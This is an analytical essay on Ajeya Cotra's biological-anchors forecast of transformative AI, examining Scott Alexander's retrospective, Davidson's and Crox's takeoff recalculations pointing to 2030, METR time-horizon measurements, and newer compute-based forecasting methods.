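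Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on software trends and had spent less time on them than on any of the other three main inputs. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, but even the 1.7-fold rate would have given a wait of about 18 years. Alexander thinks the underlying problem was that AlexNet was an easy target, so most of the simple improvements had already been made.

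The measured rate of 3.0 is uncertain. At the measured rate of physical growth, the twelve orders of magnitude take 16 years with Gundlach's software rate of 1.6 a year, and 9 years with the rate of 6 that Ho, Denain and colleagues found. The "correct" answer is therefore anywhere from 2029 to 2036, even if the distance of twelve orders is known exactly.

A single yearly rate also simplifies Cotra's forecast, because she expected spending to double only every two years after 2025. With her hardware and software assumptions, effective compute would then grow about 2.4-fold a year, and twelve orders of magnitude would take 31 years, close to the wait she forecast. Epoch AI's rate may not last either. John Crox, who rechecked Davidson's model in 2025, thought physical computation could keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030, when the data centres for one developer's next models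 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Where the date of 2030 comes from

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extends Cotra's model to the period in which AI gradually takes over human work. His best guess was that training AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that could do 20 percent of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. In his model, progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research.

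Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* kept a high requirement for the final system, with a median of 10³⁶ FLOPs using 2020 methods, about thirty times Cotra's median for a medium-horizon network. According to Alexander, the acceleration still moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox puts the original model's date at about 2040.

Alexander says that Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers gives 2030, but Crox made two changes. Crox replaced the growth rates in Davidson's model, which he gives as 2.5-fold a year, with those in Epoch AI's data, which he gives as about 12-fold. That change alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. He also cut the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOPs, which alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028. He then built scenarios in which growth slows by different amounts, and their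 dates range from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

Crox based the lower requirement on a judgement about existing AI. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research (with a range of 1 to 10 percent) and had taken about 10²⁷ effective FLOPs to train. Davidson had assumed that going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so Crox added a little over five orders of magnitude to the 10²⁷. He acknowledged that his estimate of the percentage was hard to base on evidence.

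The 2030 date is only partly a success for biological anchors. Applying new measurements of growth to the old requirement still gave 2034. The rest of the change came from replacing that requirement with one based on what current AI can do.

### Whether the choice of anchor mattered

Alexander argues that Cotra's unusual anchors made little difference to her result. He says that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the estimate. He adds that the differences between horizons look small compared with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude.

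The table tests this by starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOPs in 2020 and holding growth constant.

| Anchor | Median FLOPs | Date at 3.6-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short-horizon network | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long-horizon network | 10³⁸ | 2046 | 2034 |
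| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2051 | 2037 |

Alexander is right that the choice of anchor matters less when growth is fast. At the higher growth rate, all the anchors give dates within 13 years of one another. But switching from a short horizon to a long one still moves the date by seven years at that rate, and by nearly 13 at the rate Cotra expected. Correcting the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by nine years, so the choice of horizon matters about as much as the error in growth.

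The cancelling comes from Cotra's weights. She gave 35 percent in total to the three anchors below the medium-horizon network, and another 35 percent in total to the two above it and the possibility that even evolution's computation would be too little. With equal weight on each side, the median has to fall in the medium-horizon range. Had she moved 20 points from the long-horizon and evolution anchors to the short-horizon one, her median would have dropped by more than a factor of ten. One critic of the retrospective compared the defence to trusting an economist who predicts ordinary growth only because the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens balance each other in the forecast. The comparison is exaggerated, as the critic admits, but it illustrates why errors that happen to offset each other are no reason to trust the method that produced them.

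### Task lengths and horizon lengths

Alexander also judges between Cotra's horizons using measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

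Alexander concludes that such results rule out the "seconds" anchor, since AI can already do most tasks of that length and is not yet human-level. He also doubts that AI will need a horizon of years, because people can divide most projects into shorter tasks, and companies make progress even though employees leave. A commenter objected that departing employees pass on papers and experience, whereas a language model loses whatever is outside its context. Another replied that AI agents leave good notes for their successors.

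METR and Cotra measure different things, so the conclusion about seconds doesn't follow. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a model goes through for each piece of feedback in training, while METR's is the length of the tasks the finished model can do. Language models learn mainly with a horizon of about a second, yet they can do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this supports the hope that short-horizon training is enough for long tasks, though developers now also train models on whole problems and judge only the final answer.

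No one has yet tried a training run as large as the short-horizon anchor requires. Assuming software gains of threefold a year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs with 2020 methods, or about an eightieth of the anchor's median of 10³¹. But it was twelve times the lifetime anchor's median, so if that software rate is right, the lifetime anchor's median was probably too low.

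The horizon hypothesis predicts that training compute rises in proportion to the horizon. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, task length rose about 60-fold, while training compute rose perhaps fivefold. If software gains also tripled effective compute each year, it rose about 70-fold in total over those two and a half years. The similarity between these increases doesn't count as support for the hypothesis, because the software rate is too uncertain and task length is too different from the horizon in the hypothesis.

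METR's numbers also have limits. A model that succeeds at a task half the time is not reliable enough to replace the person who does it, and software tasks with a clear score suit AI better than most jobs do. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which METR published in March 2026, lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't show whether AI has reached the time horizon of weeks or months that the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, thinks is necessary before AI seriously speeds up its own development.

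### How much agreement with 2030 is worth

No one can yet check Cotra's estimate of the computation required, because people do not agree that any existing system is human-level or transformative. So far, only her assumptions about spending, hardware prices and software can be checked. Even if all three are right, the forecast date could be wrong by decades if the estimate of required computation is wrong.

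Alexander takes some encouragement from the recalculated date because it matches what people in the field now expect, but those expectations are an unstable standard. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes a wave of short forecasts after the first reasoning models in late 2024 and early 2025, growing scepticism during 2025, and then predictions in early 2026 that rapid self-improvement was imminent. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found the same pattern in individual forecasters. During 2025, three forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published that year, changed their predictions for a superhuman programmer to later dates, and in the first quarter of 2026 two of them changed to earlier dates again. Over this period, an unchanged model that gives 2030 would have seemed confirmed, then too early, then perhaps too late.

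One reader of the retrospective suspected that opinion had shaped the original forecast too. The reader argued that if Cotra had used a faster rate of software progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the answer respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom, since there was only one suitable study of software progress. The reader pointed out that her 2022 update had shortened the forecast through several other changes. The model therefore had room for adjustment, but the exchange is not evidence that Cotra used it to please anyone.

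The date that Cotra's model produced depended heavily on the inputs chosen. Kokotajlo went through her spreadsheet soon after she released it, substituted the values he thought more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why forecasters don't admit that intuition comes first, if the same method can produce either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. He didn't credit the biological figures with much influence on his date, either in this answer or in his earlier defence of her model.

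David Schneider-Joseph raised a more technical objection, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra judged AI methods about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, before adjusting for other considerations. She drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these are unrelated to the AI methods of 2020 and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, yet the model treats 2020 as the starting point for all later software gains. If someone had applied the same penalty in 2000, the requirement would have fallen nearly 200-fold by 2020, even at Cotra's slow rate of a factor of 1.3 a year. The objection is strong because it affects both the requirement and the software term, and correcting the growth rate does not answer it.

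Cotra's model also left out the reasoning that models do at run time before they answer. Alexander considers this a modest change. If it improved models as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, as one estimate suggests, it equalled about one year of compute growth at 10.7-fold a year. Yudkowsky disagreed in the comments, counting reasoning at run time as the kind of fairly small change within deep learning that he had predicted could upset Cotra's calculation. Another critic noted that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier models in the series had used about a hundred times more than their predecessors.

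METR's figures partly support the critics. The length of tasks that AI models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. But longer reasoning costs money each time someone uses the model, and at some point it costs more than hiring a person. Longer reasoning may have produced some abilities sooner without changing how much training a fully human-level system needs.

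Cotra gave only a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, though many forecasters now expect it by then. Marius Hobbhahn had criticised her for using fixed values for how fast hardware prices fall and software improves. If she had used a range for each, the model would have given more probability to early dates, and she might have noticed how much the forecast depended on the input she had studied least.

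### What forecasters use now

Several current methods keep Cotra's treatment of growing computation but estimate how much is required without comparing machines to the brain. Epoch AI's interactive model has the same main parts as hers: investment, hardware prices, software and the computation required. It estimates that requirement from scaling laws with the Direct Approach, which calculates how much training a model needs before a judge would have to read a very long passage to tell its writing from a person's. This replaces a guess about the brain with a measured trend, but it assumes that a model that can write indistinguishable text can also do a person's work.

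The AI Futures Project uses METR's task lengths to set the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. A simpler forecast can extrapolate the task lengths directly, without estimating computation. If models could do 16-hour tasks in March 2026 and that length doubles every four months, they reach 2,000-hour tasks, equal to a working year, after seven doublings, in mid-2028. With the older doubling time of seven months, the date is spring 2030. The forecaster still has to choose the length that counts as human-level and assume that skill at software tasks carries over to other work.

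Forecasters still make some use of biology. Davidson based his gap between partial and full automation partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size, and Crox kept that gap when he lowered the requirement. Byrnes still uses the brain to estimate how much hardware his undiscovered algorithm would need, but he doesn't use that estimate to set a date.
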